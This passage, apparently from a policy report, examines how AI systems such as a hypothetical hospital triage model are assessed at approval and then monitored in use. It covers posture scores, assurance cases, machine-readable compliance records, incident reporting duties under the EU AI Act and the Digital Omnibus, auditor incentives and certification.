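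Ferrario anticipates the objection that AI systems would go in and out of existence. He compares a failing system to a watch in pieces, which is no longer a watch and becomes a different watch when reassembled. However, his formula compares only two dates. If the triage model fell to 0.5 in March and returned to 1 in May, it would still satisfy the formula for January and June. In the text, he adds that an unbroken path of function and operation must connect the dates, which would rule this out. An auditor would have to know which version of the rule applies.

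The criterion for two systems at one time can stop people from relying on evidence about the wrong copy. Ferrario gives the example of two hospitals that buy the same tool for detecting bone fractures. One retrains its copy often on carefully chosen data. The other retrains its copy rarely and carelessly until it performs worse, so the second hospital can no longer rely on the first one's good results.

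When issuing warnings, authorities have to compare software versions as well as levels. Suppose one hospital finds a software fault that lowers its copy's level, while another runs identical software on patients whom the fault has not yet affected. Under the criterion, the two copies now count as different systems, so the finding does not carry over to the second hospital, even though it urgently needs the warning.

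Ferrario's checklist of auditable fields does include versions. It turns the criterion into three questions and assigns each answer to a document that the Act already requires:

| Question | Where the answer belongs | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Is the intended purpose the same? | Technical file, instructions for use | Purpose, context and conditions; the people concerned; excluded uses; assumptions about sensors, delays and human oversight |
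| Is the profile the same? | Technical file, risk management documents | Requirements, definitions and metrics; test procedures and data; thresholds; the rule and weights for combining metrics, with reasons; known limitations |
| Is the level the same now? | Monitoring plan and records, change logs | Current values of the same metrics; how often the provider measures them; signs of drift; incidents; version and settings; evidence that the combining rule has not changed |
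| What follows? | Audit, procurement or surveillance file | If the same: which evidence others can reuse, for how long, and what would reopen the question. If not: which answer differed, and what needs separate assessment |

Someone who rejects the theory of identity can still use this list. It requires the assessor at approval and the person monitoring later to use the same metrics and the same rule for combining them, which many of the tools discussed earlier do not require. It has no field for uncertainty, so a sensitivity of 0.85 from 60 patients would look the same as one from 6,000. Ferrario offers the framework as a conceptual aid for auditors and has not tried it on a real system.

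### A continuously updated score

Ferrario does not specify how to update the level each month. Lupo and colleagues provide a procedure in their TAIP framework, which they proposed after reviewing 13 existing frameworks. They borrow the idea of "posture" from cybersecurity, where companies continuously check whether their defences work instead of waiting for the next audit.

The record takes the form of a tree. At the top is a claim that the organisation's management is willing to defend. Assessors divide it into objectives, identify the risks to each objective and link every risk to one or more tests. A test produces a series of dated successes and failures. For the triage model, each urgent patient whose chart doctors review could be one entry, a success if the model flagged the patient and a failure if it did not. The calculation then runs from the bottom of the tree to the top:

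1. The score of a test is its share of successes over a set period.
2. The score of each risk, objective and claim is the weighted average of the scores directly below it.
3. The assessor or the software compares every score with a threshold set in advance. Any shortfall creates an exception that someone has to fix.
4. Management compares the top score with its own limits and receives a green, amber or red result.

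Organisations can repeat the calculation, by hand or automatically, on a schedule or after an event such as an update. Because the weights and thresholds stay in the record, they can compare the results over time.

Lupo and colleagues demonstrate TAIP on a fictitious Australian firm with 2,000 staff. The firm is introducing the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot and an agent that answers questions about company policy. The claim is that both systems protect data and resist attack.

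| Branch and weight | Test scores × weights | Score | Threshold of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection, 0.60 | File labels 0.78 × 0.35; blocking rules 0.85 × 0.35; logging 0.95 × 0.20; control of outside AI apps 0.90 × 0.10 | 0.85 | Pass |
| Resistance to attack, 0.40 | Simulated attacks 0.70 × 0.50; live protection 0.80 × 0.30; access control 0.90 × 0.20 | 0.77 | Fail |
| Whole claim | 0.85 × 0.60 + 0.77 × 0.40 | 0.818 | Pass |

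The result is "Green with Exceptions", even though three of ten simulated attacks succeeded. With the other scores unchanged, the total would still round to 0.80 if 39% of the attacks succeeded. Lupo and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted total can dilute a failure in one area. Their safeguard is the exception, which stays visible and requires the firm to fix the weakness. This is reasonable if managers read the exceptions as well as the colour.

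The total also looks more exact than it is. With only ten attacks, a score of 0.70 has a 95% interval from about 0.40 to 0.89, so the total would range from 0.76 to 0.86, which includes values on both sides of the threshold. TAIP provides no way to record such intervals, though Lupo and colleagues suggest uncertainty as a topic for later work. The firm is also fictitious, so the example illustrates the arithmetic but does not show how the score behaves over months of real use.

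### One score or several floors

Suppose the triage provider also wants a single score. It combines sensitivity, a fairness ratio (sensitivity for patients over 80 divided by overall sensitivity) and robustness (sensitivity when two of the five vital signs are missing). An update then improves two of the three measures:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Fairness ratio | 0.944 | 0.80 |
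| Robustness | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Score with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.893 | 0.881 |
| Score with weights 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 | 0.902 | 0.855 |

With the first weights, for example, the later score is 0.5 × 0.93 + 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.88 = 0.881. If the provider has to re-assess any version that scores below 0.88, the update passes with the first weights but needs re-assessment with the second. A much smaller change from the first weights, to 0.49, 0.31 and 0.2, also reverses the decision because it lowers the score to 0.8797.

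The update clearly harms patients over 80. With a ratio of 0.80 and an overall sensitivity of 0.93, the model now flags about 74% of the urgent patients in this group, down from 85%. A separate floor of 0.85 for the group would stop the update regardless of the weights, and the provider would know what to fix.

The floor should apply to the group's own sensitivity, not the ratio. If the model got worse only for younger patients, until overall sensitivity fell to the group's 0.85, the ratio would rise from 0.944 to 1. With the second set of weights, the score would rise from 0.902 to 0.915, although the model would miss five more of every 100 urgent patients and do no better for anyone.

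Still, a summary is useful for several reasons. Ferrario argues that separate limits are too sensitive, because a small dip in any one measure can trigger an alarm. As with drift tests on several inputs, more measures mean more false alarms. Separate limits can also miss a general decline. If sensitivity and specificity both fall from 0.90 to 0.86 and robustness falls from 0.80 to 0.76, every measure may stay within its limit while the average drops from 0.87 to 0.83. An authority that supervises hundreds of systems also needs some way to decide which to inspect first.

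Ferrario points out that assessors of other products also condense many tests into one judgement, as in the Euro NCAP star ratings for car safety. But the comparison partly supports separate minimums, because to earn a given number of stars a car must also reach a minimum score in each area of the test.

He also cites Rabanser and colleagues as an example of a combined score, but they deliberately left safety out of theirs. Their overall reliability score for AI agents is the plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness. They treat safety as a separate hard limit because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. Even their safety score, which multiplies the frequency of violations by their average severity, can hide such an agent. An agent scores 0.99 whether it commits the most serious kind of violation in 1%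 of tasks or the mildest kind in 4%.

Different settings also need different measures. Rabanser and colleagues note that having an agent take the same steps each time matters for audits but may be undesirable in creative work. Ferrario makes a similar point about explanations, which are critical in intensive care and much less important for a spam filter. He accepts that weights depend on the context and the designer, and asks only that providers declare and justify them. But scores with different weights can't be compared, which was the main reason for having a score.

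Lupo and colleagues compare their total to a supermarket bill, which adds many different items into one sum. But the items on a bill already have prices in the same currency, whereas nobody has established how many missing log entries are as serious as one missed heart attack. It is more defensible to set a separate minimum for each measure and use those minimums to decide whether a system may stay in use. A summary can then help people notice a general decline or choose which system to inspect, provided they compare only systems with the same purpose, measures and weights.

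### Arguments that new data can reopen

A falling score does not show which of the original reasons for trusting the system no longer hold. An assurance case records those reasons as a structured argument. An assurance case about safety is called a safety case, and engineers have long used safety cases in aviation, rail and nuclear power. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three elements. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, evidence is an established fact such as a test result, and an argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

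For the triage model, one argument could be that it will flag at least 85% of urgent patients in the hospital because it did so in the test and the hospital's patients resemble the test patients. This resemblance is an assumption. If the share of patients over 80 doubles, the assumption fails and the argument no longer supports its conclusion, even if nobody has yet measured a decline. The change does not affect a separate argument that vital signs reach the model in time.

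Assessors can find many of these assumptions by describing the conditions in which the system is supposed to work. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Herrera-Poyatos, Del Ser and colleagues, 2025) recommends such a description, which developers of self-driving cars call the operational design domain. It includes the surroundings, location, data sources, users, tasks and technical limits. The hospital can then monitor each condition that the argument depends on.

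Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, work out how an assurance case could change with new data. They attach labels to the individual claims that computers can read:

1. At the design stage, developers mark the claims that depend on assumptions or on evidence they do not yet have. They also estimate the cost of renewing the evidence.
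2. During use, monitors check the assumptions and keep a confidence score for certain claims. If an assumption fails, or confidence falls below a limit such as 0.95, the software reopens the claim and attaches the relevant log.
3. After an update or a persistent alarm, assessors sort the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. They plan how to renew the evidence, starting with the claims that matter most for safety or cost least to renew.
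4. Once they have new evidence, they close the claim again and give it a new version number.

This saves work because the triage provider would not have to repeat the simulation with nurses when only the mix of patients had changed. But Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the design stage. They applied it to an illustrative scenario in which a robot measures radiation in a nuclear store. Their software automatically rebuilds parts of the argument when the results of one of their two verification methods change. People still have to link the other method's results by hand.

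Lee and colleagues offer a reusable pattern for systems that change often. The pattern's main claim is that the system "remains acceptably safe" after a particular update. One supporting argument is that performance is not significantly worse than the previous version's or an alternative system's. If this were the only test and each update were compared with the previous version, all six triage updates would have passed, because a loss of 0.01 is too small to be statistically significant with 400 urgent patients. The pattern also requires performance indicators to stay within limits declared in advance, which would have stopped the series. When a system has to meet several thresholds, Lee and colleagues want developers to declare in advance how they will combine them, which prevents a provider from choosing favourable weights after seeing the results.

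The method was tried on a government pilot in which the language model GPT-4o replaced one of the two people who score bids for contracts. Bids have no objectively correct score, so the claim was that one person with AI does at least as well as two people. The pilot used the pattern for comparing a system with people but did not test the pattern for updates.

Other projects have connected assurance with monitoring more directly. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes SMIRK, an automotive system whose safety case includes a monitor for inputs unlike the training data. It also cites work in which results from operation can lead to new evidence and another safety evaluation.

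Researchers have not settled how much new evidence should reopen a claim. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) listed when and how to update a case after release as a research topic. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still calls for principled rules on how evidence from use should strengthen or invalidate a claim. Suppose the triage model flags 41 of the next 50 urgent patients, a sensitivity of 0.82 with an interval from 0.69 to 0.90. One assessor might reopen the claim that sensitivity is at least 0.85, while another might wait for more patients. The provider can avoid this dispute by writing the rule for reopening the claim into the case before release.

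### Files that software can read

People have to find and interpret an assurance case, but software can directly apply a threshold stored in a standard file format. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) adapts one such format, OSCAL, for this purpose. The US standards institute NIST developed OSCAL for cybersecurity, and the US government's FedRAMP programme requires it when authorising cloud services.

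Cilla Ugarte and colleagues add 16 properties that AI systems need. For the triage model, one entry could hold the metric (sensitivity), the threshold (at least 0.85), the reason for the threshold (nurses alone reached 0.82) and the response to a failure, which can be stopping the process, sending a warning or only logging the failure. Another property lists the stages at which the requirement applies. If the provider enters both validation and monitoring, the test software and the hospital's monitoring software read the same threshold from the same file, so nobody can accidentally replace that threshold with last month's result.

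During each training run, the software records the results, the versions of the programs it used, and fingerprints of the data and the finished model. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The hospital could use the model's fingerprint to confirm that it is running the model the provider tested. When a model fails a requirement, the software adds an item to a list of repairs.

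Cilla Ugarte and colleagues tried the format on a credit-scoring model and a system that outlines structures in medical images. The credit model used a public dataset of 1,000 loan applicants. It passed four of five requirements but failed one on age, where the ratio between age groups was 0.286 and the minimum was 0.50. They applied a corrective measure for gender, so the age problem remained on the list of repairs.

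The trial also shows that a result can be ambiguous even when the file is precise. The paper reports a gender ratio of 0.818, which passes the 0.80 threshold. It also reports a "positive rate" of 27.68% for men and 35.16% for women, and the ratio of these rates is 0.787, which would fail. The two ratios may describe different outcomes or different parts of the data, so the record has to specify what each one measures.

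None of the proposed properties covers uncertainty or how people decided the correct answers. The provider and the hospital could therefore use the same sensitivity function with different definitions of "urgent" and both satisfy the format. The free-text description could include the definition, but software would not check it.

Cilla Ugarte and colleagues designed a link to post-market monitoring, but they built only the part that works before release and left monitoring itself outside the scope of their work. The lead researcher works for Venturalítica, the company whose software they tested, so an independent trial would be valuable.

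### A joined record for the triage model

None of the papers that propose a complete record has followed a real system from approval through years of use. But the triage provider can combine the most useful parts of those records on one page without special software. Suppose a hospital has used version 1.1 of the provider's system for eight months. Its doctors have reviewed the charts of every patient over 80 and of 12 or 13 younger patients a day. They found 360 urgent patients over 80 and 276 younger ones.

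| Item | At approval | After eight months of use |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Flag, within ten minutes of arrival, adults who need a doctor within 30 minutes; a nurse decides | Unchanged |
| System | Version 1.0, cut-off 0.30, fingerprint on file | Version 1.1, same seven inputs and cut-off, new fingerprint |
| Meaning of "urgent" | At least two of three doctors agree, without seeing the model's result | Same rule, using only what the chart contained on arrival |
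| Patients | 4,000, of whom 7.5% were over 80 | 7.5% over 80; results weighted by age |
| Rule for passing | Lower end of the 95% interval reaches the floor | Unchanged |
| Changes planned in advance | Up to four retrainings a year; cut-off from 0.25 to 0.30 | One retraining |
| What reopens the assessment | A result below a floor, a new input or use, or more than 10% of patients over 80 | A result below a floor |

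The results use the same measures and floors throughout, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Measure and floor | Version 1.0, test patients | Version 1.1, test patients | Version 1.1, hospital | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all: 0.85 | 360 of 400, or 0.90 (0.87–0.93) | 356 of 400, or 0.89 (0.86–0.92) | 0.89 (0.86–0.92) | Pass |
| Sensitivity, over 80: 0.85 | 51 of 60, or 0.85 (0.74–0.92) | 51 of 60, or 0.85 (0.74–0.92) | 288 of 360, or 0.80 (0.76–0.84) | Fail |
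| Specificity: 0.85 | 3,240 of 3,600, or 0.90 (0.89–0.91) | 3,276 of 3,600, or 0.91 (0.90–0.92) | 0.90 (0.89–0.91) | Pass |
| Simulated misses that nurses corrected: 0.75 | 84 of 100, or 0.84 (0.76–0.90) | Not repeated | 85 of 100, or 0.85 (0.77–0.91) | Pass |

The model's results for the whole hospital are no cause for concern, but it clearly fails for patients over 80. Sensitivity in this group seems to have fallen from 0.85 to 0.80, but the record shows that the interval at approval already included 0.80, so the model may have been this weak from the start. To check whether the update lowered sensitivity, the provider can run version 1.0 on the same 360 patients. If it flags 290 of them, the update made almost no difference.

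The plan allows the hospital to lower the cut-off to 0.25 without a new assessment. Because the system stores every patient's score, the provider can count how many of the 72 missed patients the lower cut-off would have flagged. To pass under the provider's own rule, the lower cut-off must flag at least 32 of them and keep specificity above its floor.

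## Assigning responsibility for measuring, reporting and acting

Doctors had to review about 4,800 charts in eight months to complete the hospital's part of that record. If two doctors each spend five minutes on every chart, and a third reads those on which they disagree, the work takes at least 800 hours. The hospital pays for this work, although only the provider can retrain the model and every other hospital using it benefits for free. Unless someone has a duty to keep such a record and send it to people who can act on it, a hospital may reasonably decide to spend those hours on patients.

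### One missed patient

Suppose an 84-year-old woman arrives confused but with nearly normal vital signs. The model gives her a score of 0.27, just under the cut-off of 0.30, and the triage nurse accepts the result. Two hours later, a doctor discovers that she is having a heart attack. She survives with permanent heart damage.

The hospital's staff could notice the error first, but the patient's chart shows only a late diagnosis, so someone would have to think to look up the score. Article 26 of the AI Act requires the hospital, as deployer, to monitor the system, pass relevant findings to the provider and assign people to oversee the system. If the hospital identifies a serious incident, which includes serious harm to a person's health, it must inform the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the public body that checks products already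 on sale.

Article 26 ties the hospital's duty to monitor to the provider's instructions for use, so if these do not mention chart reviews, the hospital can argue that it need not do any. The hospital must also keep the system's logs for a suitable period, but the minimum is six months. In the example, establishing the weak result for patients over 80 took eight months. A hospital that deleted its logs after six months would have lost the earliest scores by then.

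The provider may learn of the case only if the hospital reports it. To investigate, the provider needs the woman's inputs and score, which are health data. Privacy law allows hospitals to share such data under certain conditions, but a cautious legal department may refuse. The Omnibus lets deployers process sensitive data to detect bias, but they may not share data used on this basis and must delete them once they have corrected the bias. A hospital relying on this rule could tell the provider that the model flagged 288 of 360 patients, but could not send the 360 records. It could still run version 1.0 on its own computers and report the new count.

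Confidentiality can also stop information from reaching the hospital, for example if the provider treats its results by age group as a trade secret. MedTech Europe (2026), which represents device manufacturers, has asked lawmakers to protect trade secrecy as a reason to withhold data.

Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident to the authority once it has found that its system caused the incident, or is reasonably likely to have caused it. It must report within 15 days of learning of the incident, or within 10 if someone has died. For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, so the provider of the triage model would report the woman's heart damage under the Medical Devices Regulation, which has similar deadlines. Both laws include harm that a system causes indirectly, so it would be a weak defence for the provider to say that the nurse made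 the decision.

It is less clear whether the miss counts as a fault, because the model misses one urgent patient a day even when it works as approved. Over the eight months, it missed 72 of the 360 urgent patients over 80, whereas at the sensitivity floor of 0.85 it would have missed 54. Nobody can tell which patients were the 18 extra misses, so an authority that looks only at individual incidents could overlook the problem.

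Article 88 of the Medical Devices Regulation partly solves this by requiring manufacturers to report a statistically significant increase in non-serious incidents that could change the balance of benefit and risk. Manufacturers compare the number of incidents with the frequency they declared in the technical file. If the triage file gives 15% as the expected share of missed patients over 80, then 72 of 360, or 20%, is a significant increase. Nobody can make this comparison if the file gives no figure for the group.

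The notified body that certified the model is even further from the patient, and the hospital has no duty to contact it. A provider that discovers the system presents a risk must inform the notified body, which may also find the problem in a periodic audit. The notified body can then suspend or withdraw the certificate, though this means acting against a paying client. If the provider assessed the system itself, under internal control, there is no outside assessor to inform.

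The market surveillance authority can demand documents, order a correction or take the model off the market. It may also be the only body that receives reports from several hospitals. But the authority cannot work out the model's sensitivity from ten reports of missed patients unless it knows how many urgent patients those hospitals saw.

Reports about some systems go to the EU's AI Office first. If one company develops both a general-purpose model and a recruitment tool based on it, the Omnibus requires the company to report serious incidents to the AI Office, which forwards the information to the authority in the company's country. The harm may have occurred in a different country.

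### Competing explanations

Lawmakers and companies often blame late standards for the gap between first approval and later monitoring, and the European Parliament and Council gave them as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. If late standards are the main cause, the gap should narrow once providers and hospitals have common methods. In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, Caroli objects that standards are voluntary, because companies can show compliance in other ways. She considers the member states' delay in setting up authorities to enforce the Act more important, because those authorities are legally necessary.

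Late European standards also cannot explain similar gaps elsewhere. In the United States, most public summaries for AI medical devices contain no results for separate groups of patients. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, which found that audit tools mostly covered separate stages of development. That paper appeared three years before the European Commission requested its standards.

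The difficulty of measuring trustworthiness may also explain why assessments do not connect, but it does not explain why organisations omit easy steps. In the triage example, even a clearly defined property such as sensitivity took months to check for one age group. If difficulty were the main cause, the best remedies would be shared definitions, better labels and pooled data from several hospitals. But at least three of the nine systems that experts at Amadeus examined had no adequate absolute threshold, and setting one requires a decision, not a new method of measurement.

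A third explanation is that those who pay for assessments gain little from discovering later failures. Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that a company that documents a weakness gives useful evidence to regulators, competitors and people who might sue it, a risk it could avoid by staying silent. Buyers also cannot easily reward the more honest company. The paper cites a 2026 survey of 56 venture capital practitioners, in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

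Better evidence for this explanation comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants used to choose and pay their own auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely than the others to report a reading as within the limit when it was not, and their plants polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once and did not involve AI, but it shows that payment and supervision can affect what competent auditors report. It suggests that someone other than the provider should choose the assessor, and that authorities should repeat some tests.

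Medical device manufacturers more often blame overlapping laws. The triage provider must satisfy both device law and the AI Act, each with its own requirements for documentation and monitoring. Many other digital products also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) calls for a single procedure under device law, arguing that parallel duties add work without making devices safer. Lawmakers reply in the preamble to the Omnibus that the AI Act covers additional risks, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour, and does not duplicate product law.

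If overlap is the main problem, a single file and a single assessor should help. They could prevent the triage provider from defining "urgent" differently in two documents. But hiring audits show some of the same gaps, even though device law does not cover CV-sorting tools. A single file could also lack a separate result for patients over 80.

The four causes can operate together, but incentives explain the widest range of failures. Of the four, only incentives explain why a provider might leave "51 of 60" off a certificate when the figure is already in its file. Standards, better measurement and simpler laws would make monitoring cheaper, but a hospital or provider with no reason to look for failures might still not monitor.

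### The case for independent certification

Certification is one way to change these incentives, because a company with good results could use a certificate to attract customers. To support this idea, Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared ten AI governance instruments in July 2026, one from each major category. They mention eight criteria but print ratings for seven: impact, measurement, assurance, lifecycle, market signal, credibility and legitimacy. Each rating is "strong", "partial" or "none". The table lists the "strong" and "none" ratings for each instrument; the rest are "partial".

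| Instrument | Strong | None |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO recommendation and assessment methods | Measurement, credibility, legitimacy | Market signal |
| OECD principles and guidance | Credibility | Market signal |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Measurement, lifecycle, credibility | Market signal |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Assurance, lifecycle, credibility | – |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Assurance, lifecycle, credibility | Impact, market signal |
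| HELM Safety benchmark | Measurement | Impact, market signal, legitimacy |
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Measurement, credibility | – |
| IEEE CertifAIEd | Measurement, assurance, credibility | – |
| Digital Trust Label | Measurement, assurance, market signal, credibility | – |
| Corporate toolchains | Measurement | Assurance, market signal, legitimacy |

"Impact" concerns evidence that a system benefits people, and "legitimacy" concerns whether those affected have a say. No instrument is strong on impact, which is the paper's main criticism. The ratings for measurement, assurance and lifecycle matter more for the link between approval and monitoring. Five instruments are strong on two of these, but none is strong on all three. The AI Act, for example, requires checks throughout a system's life but leaves the choice of metrics largely to the provider.

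The ratings are judgements based on desk research, and one example cannot represent a whole category. The Digital Trust Council, which published the paper, also uses it to argue for certification. Some details are out of date, such as the paper's August 2026 start date for the high-risk rules.

The proposed certificate would cover a system in use as well as a model before release. An independent body would check the system's risks and benefits and publish findings that buyers can compare. Certificates would have several levels. The lowest would rely on evidence that responsible companies already collect, and higher levels would require better evidence of results.

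Papakonstantinou and colleagues point to SOC 2, a voluntary standard for data security that spread because large customers began to demand it from suppliers. Hospitals could similarly make a certificate a condition of purchase. The law would still set the minimum, and the certificate would show which suppliers exceed it. In June 2026, the US state of Connecticut adopted a pilot programme for independent organisations that verify AI systems, and the paper cites this as early political support.

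Cost is a serious objection. Papakonstantinou and colleagues reply that leading AI companies already have test results, logs and incident records, so a certifier would mainly need to standardise and check them. This is plausible for a large AI company, but the triage provider does not have the hospital's charts or its doctors' judgements. Someone would still have to pay for the 800 hours of reviews, and a small hospital might not be able to afford them.

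There may also be too few assessors. In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Vera Lúcia Raposo notes that notified bodies able to assess products under several EU laws remain scarce. The Omnibus lets existing product assessors examine AI systems, but according to its preamble only for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period would end about six months before the AI rules for medical devices begin, so these assessors will need a new designation. Certifying systems in use would add to the demand for assessors, because one triage model in 40 hospitals could require 40 separate assessments.

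Certifiers may also depend on the companies they assess. The French company PIP sold breast implants filled with unapproved industrial silicone, which its notified body, TÜV Rheinland, did not detect despite repeated audits. The German Medical Association (2026) calls the scandal decisive for today's device regulation, which includes a new requirement for unannounced audits. Papakonstantinou and colleagues recognise the danger and call for public-interest governance and regular checks that different certifiers reach consistent results. They do not settle who would choose and pay the certifier, a question central to the experiment in Gujarat.

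The comparison with LEED, a certificate for green buildings, raises another problem because a building can earn LEED certification without performing well on every criterion. If a triage certificate worked the same way, a low rate of false alarms could make up for missed patients over 80. An AI certificate could use levels safely only if every level required the same minimum results for safety and fairness.

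### How medical devices and aviation make the link

Both fields have rules that turn an event in use into a decision about an approved product.

| | Medical devices in the EU | Aviation in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Manufacturers report serious incidents and significant trends | Staff and companies report listed events, including some near misses |
| Data flow | Reports go to national authorities. Notified bodies may see those about devices they certified | Reports go from staff to employer to authority, then to a shared European database |
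| Power | Authorities can order a withdrawal, and notified bodies can suspend certificates | The regulator can require every operator of an aircraft type to inspect or repair it |

The device system resembles what the triage model needs, because trend reports compare results in use with figures in the original file. Its weak point is what it requires of hospitals. The German Medical Association points out that EU device law has no equivalent of the deployer, and so none of the deployer's duties. Some countries, including Germany, do require hospitals to report serious incidents under national law. US hospitals have ten working days to report deaths linked to a device to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer.

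Aviation depends less on one company's willingness to report. In the EU, pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance staff must report listed events within 72 hours, and their employer has another 72 hours to inform the authority. The law limits punishment for honest mistakes, so staff have less reason to hide them. A nurse who accepted the model's result would need similar protection to report the missed heart attack openly. Regulators could extend mandatory reporting and this protection to AI fairly easily.

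The technical side of aviation is harder to copy. Aircraft of one type share a design that the regulator has approved, and airlines record changes to each aircraft. Hospitals may run different versions of a triage model with different cut-offs, so a fault in one may not exist in the others. Aircraft accidents are also hard to overlook, whereas a late diagnosis caused by AI may go unnoticed because late diagnoses are common even without it.

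*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) describes an imagined accident in which a forklift's AI braking system fails to recognise a worker, and nobody has a record that would show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. Something like a flight recorder could help investigators there, because everyone knows that a collision has happened. In the triage case, however, the log shows a score of 0.27 but not that the woman needed a doctor, so a hospital needs regular chart reviews as well as incident reports.

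### Whether the Omnibus simplified the AI Act

The European Parliament presented the Omnibus as a simplification that keeps the AI Act's main provisions. EDRi and its partners call it deregulation and object that it lets companies use potentially harmful systems for longer without the full safeguards. Raposo, by contrast, considers the high-risk rules excessive. She argues that the Omnibus mainly bought time and left the problems with standards, assessors and overlapping authorities unresolved. In her view, complicated rules favour companies with enough money and lawyers to deal with them.

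The Omnibus does simplify some requirements. A product that falls under both Annex I and Annex III now follows one assessment procedure, and assessors can apply once to work under several laws where product law provides for it. Under certain conditions, AI systems that meet the security requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act also count as meeting those of the AI Act.

One rule change could even improve the flow of information. If a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must now disclose the system's known limitations and the ways it fails, and authorities can fine the provider if it does not. The duty does not apply if the original provider clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

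The delay matters more for monitoring than these improvements do, because the improvements mostly concern what providers do before release, while the delay also covers Article 26. Hospitals therefore have no duty under that article to monitor a high-risk system until December 2027 at the earliest. Critics on both sides are right that extra time alone will not produce the missing figures.

The Omnibus also moved machinery out of the AI Act's main high-risk rules. The European Commission must write similar requirements into machinery law by August 2028. Lawmakers listed the articles that these requirements must reflect, including those on provider monitoring and incident reporting, but left out Article 26, which covers deployers. The AI Act's specific duties for deployers may therefore disappear for these machines, although employers still have duties under workplace safety law.

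The same could happen to hospitals under the Commission's December 2025 proposal, which would move medical devices out of the AI Act's main rules as well. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that the European Parliament will vote on the wider reform of device law in December 2026. The German Medical Association wants lawmakers either to drop the move or to write the AI Act's requirements, including the duties of deployers, into device law. It also wants the replacement rules to be in force before the old ones lapse. If lawmakers adopted the Commission's proposal unchanged, the triage provider would still have to monitor its model under device law, but national law and the purchase contract would determine whether the hospital had to tell the provider about the missed heart attack.
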